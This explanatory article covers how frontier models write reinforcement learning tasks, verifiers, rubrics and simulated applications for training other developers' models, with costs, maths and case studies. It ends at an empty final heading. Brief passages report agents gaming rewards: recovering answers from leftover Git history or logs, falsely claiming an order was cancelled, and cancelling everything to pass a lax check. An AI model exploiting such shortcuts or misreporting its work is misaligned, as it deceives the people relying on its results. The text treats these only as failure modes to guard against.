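# Using frontier models to write the tasks, tests and rubrics for a rival's reinforcement learning

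## What a reinforcement learning environment contains and which parts another model can write

The developer of a large language model first trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then trains it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Much of this further training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts exercises, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

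A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, the setting in which a model attempts it, and a verifier that scores the attempt. Human experts can write the tasks and verifiers, and so can another language model. A developer can pay for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at the time, and have it write environments for training the developer's own, weaker model. Access is usually through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Here, the frontier model is called the author model, and the developer's model is called the trained model. This practice differs from the better-known answer distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them.

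### The practice loop

In each round of training, the training program gives the model being trained a task, and the model makes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a numerical score, the reward. The training program then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make higher-scoring attempts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

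*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run, in which the Chinese developer trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions to copy. Each of the 10,400 rounds used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The verifiers were simple rule-based programs that compared a mathematical answer with the known one or ran the submitted code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for laying out its response in the required format. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

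A raw score does not settle how far to adjust the model. If every attempt at a task passes, there is nothing to prefer in any of them; if one passes and the rest fail, that one deserves a lot of weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced what is now a common way of handling this, the group-relative advantage, which measures each attempt against the other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

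Here r is the attempt's own reward and A its advantage. Suppose an author model has written a task that asks for a function to merge overlapping meetings in a calendar, together with ten unit tests, small programs that each run the function on a chosen input and check the result. The trained model makes eight attempts. Three pass every test and earn 1. Five go wrong when one meeting lies wholly inside another, and earn 0. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each passing attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. (This is the population form of the standard deviation, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, also use. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gets +1.21 and −0.72.)

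For pass/fail rewards the formula simplifies. If a fraction p of the group passes, a pass is worth √((1 − p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65. When all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the task, so the task's writer has to set its difficulty carefully. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Even at a 2% pass rate, the model would learn nothing from most groups of sixteen attempts, because only about 28% of them would contain a success.

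Two later variants still compare attempts within a group but change the details. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation (the calendar example then gives +0.625 and −0.375), and DAPO discards tasks on which no attempt succeeds.

### Where the author model's text goes

The training program multiplies each advantage by a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so as to make that attempt's text more probable. Leaving out two safeguards that restrain the size of the changes, the update has this form:

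change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(o | q)

The prompt is q, the attempt is o, and π(o | q) is the probability that the trained model assigns to that attempt after reading the prompt. In the calendar example, the author model wrote q and the tests that determine r and therefore A. The trained model wrote o, which is the only text that the update makes more or less probable, so the training program never teaches the trained model to reproduce anything the author model wrote.

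The same expression also describes imitation. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of training methods, supervised fine-tuning (the standard way of imitating) takes o from a prepared set of answers and gives every answer a weight of 1. If a frontier model wrote those answers, the trained model learns to reproduce the frontier model's text token by token.

An environment passes on much less information per attempt. A pass/fail verifier returns a single bit, and in the basic version of the method every token of the attempt shares the same advantage. The model being trained must therefore already be able to find a solution some of the time. DeepSeek-AI make a similar point about their own base model, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and so could generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. A developer with a poor base model would probably gain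 little even from excellent environments.

Some mistakes still get through. Suppose one of the ten calendar tests is wrong and fails one of the three correct attempts. The two attempts that pass now get +1.73 each, and the correct attempt that failed gets −0.58. The update makes that correct answer less likely, and the same thing happens each time the bad test fails another correct attempt.

### The parts of an environment

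The setting includes the actions the model can take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents, and whatever determines their effects, such as files, a database or the state of a simulated application. Barber and Denain use "environment" only for this part and "task" for the prompt and its grader, but they note that people use the terms loosely and that vendors often build and sell the two together.

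One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table showing revenue by region. In the formal terms that Li and colleagues borrow from older reinforcement learning, the workbook's contents are the state, and clicks and keystrokes are the actions. The imitation Excel's code is the transition function, which determines how each action changes the state. What the program sends back to the model is an observation. The reward function compares the finished table with a reference. One such application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one, because copying a code repository at a given moment is easy.

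Some tasks need almost no surrounding environment. Each of the 26,000 mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1* needed only a question and a known answer. The bug-fixing problems came with a description of the fault, the faulty code and unit tests. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. The available verifiers therefore limit which tasks a developer can use.

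Nearly everything in an environment is text or code, so an author model can write nearly all of it, including the task wording, the invented database records, the imitation application, and the unit tests. Where no program can check the answer, the model can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that task. It can also write a reference solution, which the builders treat as correct and use to check the task and its tests.

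Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts at the tasks. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, points out that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. A developer that obtained every environment from a frontier model would still need the chips to generate its own model's attempts.

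### Three uses of a frontier model

| Use | What the developer buys | When the calls happen | Whether they recur | Where the frontier model's output ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying answers to imitate | Worked answers, or records of whole tasks | Before training | Once per example; the developer can reuse the file | In the text that the trained model learns to reproduce |
| Judging attempts | A score for each attempt | During training | With every attempt, and again in the next run | In the reward |
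| Building environments | Tasks, software, unit tests, rubrics | Before training | Once per environment, plus repairs and harder replacements | In the prompt, the setting and the verifier |

A model that judges attempts during training has to read and score each one, so its work grows with the number of attempts, while the work of building environments grows with the number of tasks. A judge would have had to read all 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. The reasoning data listed by DeepSeek-AI contain roughly 80,000 questions. Drafting an environment five times for each question would take an author model about 400,000 calls, and the developer could keep the results for its next model. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes similar reuse of purchased website copies, which a laboratory pays for once and uses again for later models.

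Cost is one reason to doubt that developers rely heavily on a rival's best model as a judge. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert argues that graders in reinforcement learning are messy and that nobody can afford the strongest models in that role, though Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude models to grade against rubrics. Lambert's objection about cost applies much less to building environments, where calls to the rival's model are needed only until the environment works and again when its tasks need replacing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model being trained passes it about 70% of the time, after which someone has to write a harder one.

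### Cases on the boundary

Whether a reference solution written by a frontier model amounts to answer distillation depends on how the developer uses it. DeepSeek-AI collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that do not publish their test cases, and had its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. It then used submissions known to be correct to find invalid tests, and submissions known to be wrong to find which tests caught errors. No model learned to reproduce the submissions in this procedure, so if a competitor's model had written the correct ones, DeepSeek-AI would have gained better tests but no text to imitate.

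If the developer keeps the file of reference solutions and fine-tunes its model on them a month later, that is answer distillation, even though the file and the earlier API calls are the same. A whole environment can also be used in either way. A developer can use it for reinforcement learning, or can run a frontier model in it, save the successful attempts and train its own model to copy them. The companies that sell environments often cannot tell which of these their customers do. Barber and Denain asked one founder how much buyers used environments to produce examples for imitation, and the founder found the question pretty hard to answer. Another said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

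A company can also use distillation to train a model to imitate its other models. Microsoft AI (2026) began reinforcement learning on MAI-Thinking-1 before the model had seen any reasoning traces, the working that models write out before an answer. It trained three specialist models and then, according to Interconnects, combined them by fine-tuning on the traces they had produced. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, may have indirectly imitated a rival's models before its reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

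One model can write a rubric and another can use it to score attempts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each of 20,000 medical prompts. During training, the smaller gpt-4o-mini scored 16 attempts per prompt by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That came to 320,000 attempts in each pass through the prompts. Writing the rubrics is part of building the environment, while scoring the attempts is judging. OpenAI supplied the models for both, but a developer that used its own model as the judge would have needed OpenAI only for the rubrics.

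GPT-4o had reference answers when it wrote those rubrics, so some of the answers' content could reach the trained model through the criteria. A smaller experiment on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, shows this effect. Training with model-written rubrics gave a score of 35.9% when the rubric writer had reference answers and 32.0% when it did not. Fine-tuning on expert answers gave 20.4%. HealthBench itself marks by rubric, which probably favours a model trained on rubrics, so the gap to fine-tuning may overstate the difference in medical skill. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that building an environment transfers no knowledge from the reference answers. The trained model is rewarded for their content, even though it does not copy their wording.

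A developer can also collect a judge model's verdicts before training. To train a reward model for helpfulness (a model that outputs a score), DeepSeek-AI had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs. The reward model then scored answers during reinforcement learning. If a competitor's model had made the comparisons, the calls to it would have ended before training began, as in environment-building, but the reward model would have learned to reproduce the competitor's verdicts. This case therefore fits only partly under environment-building.

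Some writers use "distillation" broadly enough to include building environments with another developer's model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model at least partly generated, which includes tasks and rubrics, and Interconnects regards all synthetic data from a model one does not own as arguably distillation. The narrower usage preserves a real difference in what the trained model learns to reproduce.

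### Why environments became scarce

Unlike the web pages that developers used as training text, most environments did not already exist. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, observes that builders have to make every part: the software, the tasks and the verifiers. Developers were also putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, and much of that power is wasted without enough good tasks. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

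Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most tasks and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training, so a broken task can waste more money than it cost to buy. Their interviewees found it harder to check experts' work as the volume grew than to find the experts, and one worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the job. Some vendors now use models openly and on a large scale. Dagher reports that the chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data and environments, has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens than on its employees.

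## How a frontier model writes training tasks

A developer that simply asked a frontier model for ten thousand training tasks would probably get many versions of the same few. In published methods, the developer therefore gives the model varied seed material to generate tasks from, and removes near-duplicates. It then checks that each task has a solution, measures how often a model succeeds at it, and removes tasks that overlap with benchmarks, the standard tests later used to evaluate the trained model.

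The seed can be a two-word topic, so the author model has to invent the whole task. It can also be existing software, whose programmers have already written the code, many of the tests and sometimes the solution.

### Puzzle generators

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to write puzzle generators from topics such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation". Each generator is a short Python program with three functions: one creates random puzzles at a chosen difficulty, one puts a puzzle into English, and one marks an answer. Once the program works, it can produce any number of puzzles without further calls to Claude.

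One of these programs creates a task by filling a square grid with random numbers from 1 to 9. The task is to find the path with the smallest total from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down. The grid's side length is the difficulty level plus two. At level 2 the grid is 4 × 4 and has 20 possible paths, few enough for a person to add up by hand. At level 5 it is 7 × 7 and has 924. The verifier finds the answer by computing the smallest total for reaching each square in turn, so even at level 5 it computes only 49 totals.

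To get topics, He and colleagues showed Claude one problem from each part of two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and KOR-Bench, and asked for keywords. They removed duplicates, added computer science terms by hand, and dropped topics that no rule could check. This left about 100 keywords. Claude wrote eight generators for each keyword, about 800 in total.

Claude then reviewed the generators. Each had to either check answers without relying on a stored one or pose a problem that is easy for a computer but hard by hand. The English questions had to be complete and free of loopholes. A generator that failed went back to Claude with a list of its faults and was discarded if it failed again. Finally, Claude attempted puzzles at five difficulty levels, and the researchers kept a generator only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This removed puzzles that Claude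 always solved or never solved. About half of the generators survived, 418 in total, and they produced 16,000 training questions. Since the same model wrote, reviewed and attempted the puzzles, a misunderstanding common to all three steps could have gone unnoticed.

After 400 steps of reinforcement learning on these puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard, its score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each kind of question would have scored 13.1%.

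### Software tasks from real repositories

A repository holds a project's code and a record of its changes. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which contains the edited lines, a description and often new tests.

A developer can make a bug-fixing task by planting a bug in working code, or by going back to the code as it stood before a real fix. Either way, a correct solution exists before anyone writes the task, so the solvability check is mechanical. At least one test has to fail on the faulty code and pass on the correct code. (How good those tests are is a separate problem.)

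In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues planted bugs in 128 Python projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out how to install each project and run its tests, and one of the researchers spent about 18 hours checking the results. OpenAI's o3-mini was the main model for writing bugs, and simple editing rules produced others at no cost. The researchers kept every bug that broke at least one passing test, which gave them 50,137 tasks.

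| How the bug arises | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks kept | Score after fine-tuning on such tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model adds a subtle bug to a working function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| A rule edits the code, for example by deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| A program merges several working bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | Not tested |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
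| A model undoes a real pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |

For the last column, Yang and colleagues took each kind of task, collected successful attempts at it by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fine-tuned a small model on 507 of them. They then tested the small model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug-fixing tasks that people have checked. Of the methods in which a model writes the bug, asking for one outright had the highest yield but produced the least useful tasks. The other three scores are within the margin of error of one another, so paying for a model to rewrite functions brought no measurable gain over using editing rules, which are free. The small models were trained by imitation, and the ranking might differ under reinforcement learning.

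The whole dataset cost $1,360, including written descriptions of only 10,000 bugs. Describing the rest, at about 2.5 cents each, would have added roughly $1,000, bringing the total to less than 5 cents a task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 or more for a task. The planted bugs look like better value in this comparison than they are, because they are small, with the median one changing five lines.

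Baidu's Qianfan Team (2026), in *SWE-Hub*, concedes that a trivial change, such as a reversed comparison, passes the check but offers little to learn from. Its system therefore adds an agent, a model that can run commands and act over many steps, to plant bugs that cause failures in a distant part of the program. The agent makes an edit for a plausible reason, supposedly to speed up the code for example, that breaks something another component relies on. A separate agent writes the bug report. The system can also delete the bodies of working functions and have two other agents write a specification for rebuilding them, with the deleted code as the reference solution. Baidu gives no counts or yields, so it is hard to tell how well any of this works at scale.

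Some faults are in the machine's setup and leave the project's code intact. In *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote instructions for sabotage and an agent carried them out on a working installation. In one case, the agent overwrote part of two system libraries, which broke the data-analysis package pandas and some basic Linux commands. A model then wrote a request for help from the sabotage instructions and the list of failed tests. The 4,066 sets of instructions yielded 1,655 tasks (41%) in 29 repositories. The paper does not name the model that did the writing. The work used 2.3 billion tokens, about 1.4 million per task. Letting an agent explore evidently uses far more tokens than asking for a single edited function.

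Building tasks from real fixes makes them more varied but requires far more sorting. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 6 million pull requests. A model discarded the poor ones, leaving 1 million, and later steps reduced these to 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. DeepSeek models set up the software and wrote the tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the task descriptions because, in trials, its descriptions were more consistent and revealed less of the solution.

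Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba worked on a larger scale in *SWE-Universe*. They narrowed 33.3 million pull requests to about 1 million and obtained 807,693 tasks. Their yield was much higher, probably in part because the initial sorting kept only pull requests that already contained tests.

Neither the builder nor the bug-writer has to be a frontier model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to build tasks, and it produced a working task from 78.4% of 320 trial pull requests, against 77.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of two pull requests. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a bug-planting model with 9 billion weights that learned from 13,407 real fixes run in reverse.

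### Matching difficulty to the trained model

If the trained model solves a task with probability p and makes eight independent attempts, the chance that all eight score alike, and so teach it nothing, is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

where the first term is the chance that all eight succeed and the second the chance that all eight fail.

| Success rate p | Chance that all eight attempts score alike | Average attempts needed for one useful group |
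| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 104 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 24 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 8.1 |

A task that the model solves one time in twenty takes about three times as much computing power per useful group as one it solves half the time. The calculation has to be done for each task separately, because a collection with an average success rate of 50% produces no useful groups if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others.

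The author model cannot determine p from the text of a task, because p depends on the trained model's weights and changes as training proceeds. Asking another model to rate difficulty gives only a rough guide. Yang and colleagues trained a model to label tasks by difficulty, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. The labels put the tasks in the right order, but a much weaker model could have failed nearly all of them.

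Measuring how hard a task is for a model requires having that model attempt it. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues ran the model they were training on their tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard. After training, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 42.0% on a benchmark of bug-fixing in several programming languages, up from about 32%. They did not report a run without the filter, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to the improvement.

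He and colleagues calibrated their puzzles on Claude's success rate, which is a poor guide to the success rate of a model with 7 billion weights. To compensate, their training program had the model attempt each question sixteen times and discarded all sixteen attempts if they scored the same. It drew 384 questions at a time to fill a batch of 128. This filtering adjusts automatically as the model's success rate p changes, but the developer still pays for the discarded attempts.

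Measuring p in advance also takes a lot of compute. If a developer runs eight trial attempts at a task with a 5% success rate, it will see no successes 66% of the time and may discard the task as impossible. With 64 attempts, that risk falls below 4%. But 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks would be 6.4 million attempts, more than the entire DeepSeek-R1-Zero training run used. A developer can use less compute by setting aside the tasks the model fails in a short trial and trying them again later, when the model has improved.

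Difficulty seems to matter less for imitation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a stronger model's successful attempts at tasks of four difficulty levels. The scores, from easiest to hardest, were 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. The student model always had a successful attempt to copy, however hard the task was.

### Repetition and narrow variety

Lin and colleagues included the titles of earlier tasks in each new prompt and told the model not to reuse their themes. The tasks were still spread unevenly across the 29 repositories. Five repositories supplied 45% of the tasks, including 242 from pandas, while three supplied two each.

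Removing duplicate words can still leave duplicate ideas. The keyword list of He and colleagues contains both "topological sort" and "topological sorting". When they later grouped a sample of their puzzles by the reasoning required, one group contained three differently worded versions of the same scheduling problem. By their measure, the collection was still much more varied than SynLogic, a set of 35 hand-designed puzzle types.

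Variety appears to matter more than volume. He and colleagues kept the total near 16,000 questions and varied the number of generators. A model trained on 40 puzzles from each of 400 generators scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. The score was 69.9% with 160 puzzles from each of 100 generators, and slightly higher, at 71.2%, with 640 from each of 25. Lin and colleagues likewise found that when a model had exactly 100 attempts to imitate, its scores rose as the attempts came from more repositories.

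Planted bugs are also less varied than real ones. Zhao and colleagues had a DeepSeek model sort the tasks in several datasets into ten categories, and found that those of Yang and colleagues were heavily weighted towards simple errors of logic. Real projects have more bugs of other kinds, such as mismatches in how two components call each other. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on attempts from each dataset. It scored 64.0% with their own tasks, 54.6% with the 50,000 mostly planted bugs, and 54.8% with SWE-Gym, an older set of 2,400 real tasks. The datasets differ in size as well as variety, so the ten-point lead is hard to interpret. The near-tie between the other two is more informative, because the mostly planted set scored no higher than SWE-Gym despite having about twenty times as many tasks.

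There is no accepted way to measure how diverse training environments are. Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking whether environments are correct are well established, but that diversity and complexity have been studied too little.

### Descriptions that say too little or too much

A programmer usually writes a pull request's description after making the change, so the description may explain the fix. Deleting the explanation can make the task impossible, because the tests may call a new function whose name appears nowhere else. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave Gemini both the pull request and the tests and told it to state the required behaviour and any new names without hinting at how to make the fix.

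Four doctoral students then audited 100 of the finished tasks and found that 94 had a sound description, sound tests and a working setup. At that rate the full collection would contain about 6,000 defective tasks, though with a sample of only 100 the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3,000 to 12,000. Chen and colleagues list ambiguous or incomplete descriptions among the remaining faults. The automatic checker they built to find such faults was right on only 78.7% of the tasks that people had labelled.

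The opposite fault is to reveal the answer. In *SWE-Hub*, a filter rejects any bug report that names the altered function as the cause or proposes a fix. When Yang and colleagues put the text of a failing test into the description, the model they trained tried to reproduce the bug on only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for a model trained on ordinary descriptions. The two models scored 7.3% and 7.7% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

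A deliberate hint can be useful. Lin and colleagues added vague hints about where the problem was, and the number of usable successful attempts rose from 104 to 291. Models trained on equal numbers of attempts scored almost the same whether or not those attempts used hints. In reinforcement learning, a hint might let a model learn from a task it would otherwise never solve.

Answers can also leak through files accidentally left in the environment. Some of the successful attempts that Lin and colleagues collected involved recovering the original state from old Git records or installation logs. These shortcuts would have earned full reward in reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues removed these attempts, along with those that took fewer than 20 steps, for a total of 126 out of 417. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by deleting all later history from the repository before an attempt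 begins.

### Tasks that the author model cannot solve

If the author model writes both a question and its answer, it can reliably set only questions that it can answer itself. If it writes a program to check answers instead, it can also set some questions that it can't answer, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as in Sudoku.

He and colleagues tested this by changing the source of the reward. The trained model reached 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard with answers that Claude had reasoned out in words, 74.9% with answers computed by Claude's code, and 75.2% with programs that checked answers. Using code therefore accounted for nearly all the gain, and checking an answer instead of computing one added very little. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the three methods performed about equally. The difficulty filter also partly restores the limit, because it removes any generator whose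 puzzles Claude fails at every difficulty level.

Tasks from repositories avoid the limit in another way, because the solution already exists. A weaker model or a simple rule created most of Yang and colleagues' tasks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 36% of 17,906 attempts at them. The existing tests impose a different limit, because a planted bug that no test detects never becomes a task. *SWE-Hub* acknowledges that these undetected bugs may be the subtlest and most serious.

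### Overlap with benchmarks

Training on benchmark questions makes a model's high scores a poor measure of its ability. Builders of repository tasks can prevent the most obvious form of this by excluding the benchmark's projects. Yang and colleagues excluded all 12 repositories in SWE-bench, and Zhao and colleagues excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues describe removing the overlapping pull requests. This is a weaker safeguard if other changes to the same projects remain, because a model could still become familiar with the code.

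Puzzles don't come from repositories, so they can't be kept separate from a test by excluding the test's repositories. For their puzzles, He and colleagues took many of the topics from BIG-Bench Hard and then used that benchmark to measure the result. The topics were keywords of one or two words, which could hardly have carried whole questions into the training data, but the trained model still practised the kinds of reasoning on the test. BIG-Bench Extra Hard covers the same skills, so it is not an independent test either.

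The mathematics results are better evidence of general improvement. To check for overlap between the GSM8K problems and the puzzles, He and colleagues had Claude summarise both, then compared the summaries on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.36, and the closest 1% of pairs scored about 0.58 or more. In their separate comparison of puzzles, pairs with the same underlying problem usually scored 0.8 or more. Overlap with the AIME is even less likely because its problems are so specialised, but the gain of 4.2 percentage points on that test is little more than one extra problem out of 30.

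## How a frontier model builds the software worlds in which agents practise

A coding task taken from a repository comes with a working program for the model to act on, but a task such as handling customers' orders or booking flights does not. In these tasks the agent acts by calling tools, which are small functions that, for example, look up a customer's orders or cancel one. Each result has to be consistent with everything the agent has already done, so if it cancels an order and then looks it up, the order must appear as cancelled. The environment therefore needs a database that holds the current state, code for the tools, an interface for calling them, and starting data that makes the tasks possible.

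Real services are a poor place for agents to practise. Many have no public API, an agent's mistakes can have real consequences, and a developer can't reset someone else's service after each attempt. Reinforcement learning also needs many copies of the service at once, since all the attempts in a group should start from the same state. A developer can instead have an author model write a small imitation of the service. Alibaba and Xiaomi have reportedly used Claude for such work.

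A language model could also simulate the software by making up a plausible response to every tool call. But that takes a model call at every step, and a response may contradict an earlier one. Ordinary code, once written, takes very little compute to run and keeps a consistent record.

### A thousand small applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline in which OpenAI's GPT-5 was the author model. They started with the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 expand these into 1,000 scenarios, such as a warehouse inventory system or a booking service for vets. One filter removed scenarios in which users mostly read, such as news sites, because an agent there would change nothing in the database. Another removed near-duplicates.

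GPT-5 then wrote ten tasks for each scenario, before any of the software existed. These tasks served as the specification for everything built afterwards. If one task is to cancel an order, for example, the database needs a table of orders with a status column. GPT-5 designed the tables and filled them with sample records. The records also had to suit the tasks, since an agent can't update the stock of a product that isn't in the database.

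GPT-5 then described each tool's inputs and outputs before writing the Python code, because in early trials, code written directly for 30 or more tools often had inconsistent interfaces. The average application had 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Finally, GPT-5 wrote a program for each task to check whether an attempt had succeeded.

The pipeline ran each database, set of records and program as soon as GPT-5 had written it. If something crashed, a separate model call summarised the error, and GPT-5 tried again with the summary in its prompt, up to five times. These stages succeeded 87–88% of the time and took about 1.1 attempts on average. To save money, the pipeline accepted a database if fewer than 10% of its tables failed, but the finished application had to start. The model calls cost well under a dollar per application, and the tool descriptions were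 the most expensive part.

### Checking an attempt against the database

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order for a desk lamp. The verifier copies the database before the attempt and compares the copy with the database afterwards.

| Database entry | Before | After a correct attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1041 (kettle), status | processing | processing |
| Order 1042 (desk lamp), status | processing | cancelled |
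| Desk lamps in stock | 6 | 7 |

The attempt passes if the lamp order's status is now "cancelled", the stock of lamps has risen by one, and nothing else has changed. An agent that tells the customer the order is cancelled without calling the tool fails, because the database hasn't changed. An agent that cancels both orders also fails. The agent can find the order by customer name or by product, since only the final state counts.

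This kind of check is reliable only if the tool code is correct and the list of expected changes is complete. If the cancellation tool has a bug and doesn't return the lamp to stock, every correct attempt fails. An agent that cancels every order in the shop passes if the verifier checks only the lamp's order.

Because generated applications have such bugs, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both the results of the database comparison and a record of the attempt, and had it decide whether the agent had completed the task. In one case, an agent mistakenly duplicated an event and added a session to the duplicate. Every tool call had succeeded, so the record looked fine, but the database showed that the original event was unchanged.

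Combining the two kinds of check worked better than using either alone. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each kind of check and tested it on BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calling. The model scored 53.8% before training, 55.5% after training in which GPT-5 saw only the record of the attempt, 60.0% with the database check alone, and 65.9% with both.

The frontier model therefore kept working during training, as a judge. GPT-5's verdicts cost about $1.80 for each training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or at most $173 for a run of 96 steps. At the same price per attempt, judging all 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would cost roughly $9,300. These prices seem to weaken Lambert's objection that nobody can afford the strongest models as judges, although longer attempts or a more expensive judge would cost more.

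### Working out the correct final state

Someone still has to determine what the database should look like after a correct attempt. In *AutoForge*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba worked this out by carrying out the task themselves. A language model designed the database and wrote the code from written descriptions of a set of tools. It also marked which tools produce output that another tool can use. A program followed these links at random to generate sequences of tool calls, such as finding a customer, listing the customer's orders and cancelling one. The model then merged sequences to make harder tasks and added reasoning steps, such as adding up prices.

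Next, the model filled the database and drafted a customer's request to match the sequence. The pipeline executed the sequence and saved the final state of the database. The model then reworded the request to sound natural and give only the necessary information. During training, an attempt scored 1 if it left the database in exactly the saved state, and 0 otherwise.

Executing the sequence proves that the tools can produce the target state, but the reworded request may not fully describe that state. If the rewording drops a necessary detail, a sensible attempt can fail. Comparing final states also can't check a task that only asks for information, because the correct final state is the same as the starting state and an agent that did nothing would pass.

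*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) specified the solution before building the world. The author model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first wrote a blueprint of the steps to the answer, the records these steps need, and the traps to place around them. In one task, a purchasing manager suspects that a report was wrong and asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The blueprint requires the agent to pick out the right deliveries, calculate the share that arrived on time, and find the required share in a table of company policies.

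The pipeline then built a table of 800 deliveries and another of 200 policies. The traps included an 85% threshold that applies to a different measure, and results that continue on a second page. To get the answer, the pipeline ran the blueprint's steps on the finished tables instead of using a number Claude had proposed. Of 96 deliveries, 78 were on time, or 81.25%, which is below the required 90%.

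Both methods therefore compute the answer from a world that exists. Planning the solution first lets the builder deliberately make a task harder by adding traps or leaving more out of the request. Noronha and colleagues compared their tasks with tasks from Agent World Model that used the same seven tools. They called a task easy for Claude Opus 4.6 if the model averaged at least 0.8 over eight attempts. 90% of the Agent World Model tasks were easy, compared with 51% of their own tasks at the harder of two settings.

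With the extra control, a task costs $2–5 using a mid-priced author model, according to Noronha and colleagues, compared with less than ten cents for an Agent World Model task. They estimate that an expert would charge $500–1,000. They offer little evidence on training. In a single run on 600 instruction-following tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model's reward rose over 500 steps, but they did not test the model on other tasks.

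### What agents learned in generated applications

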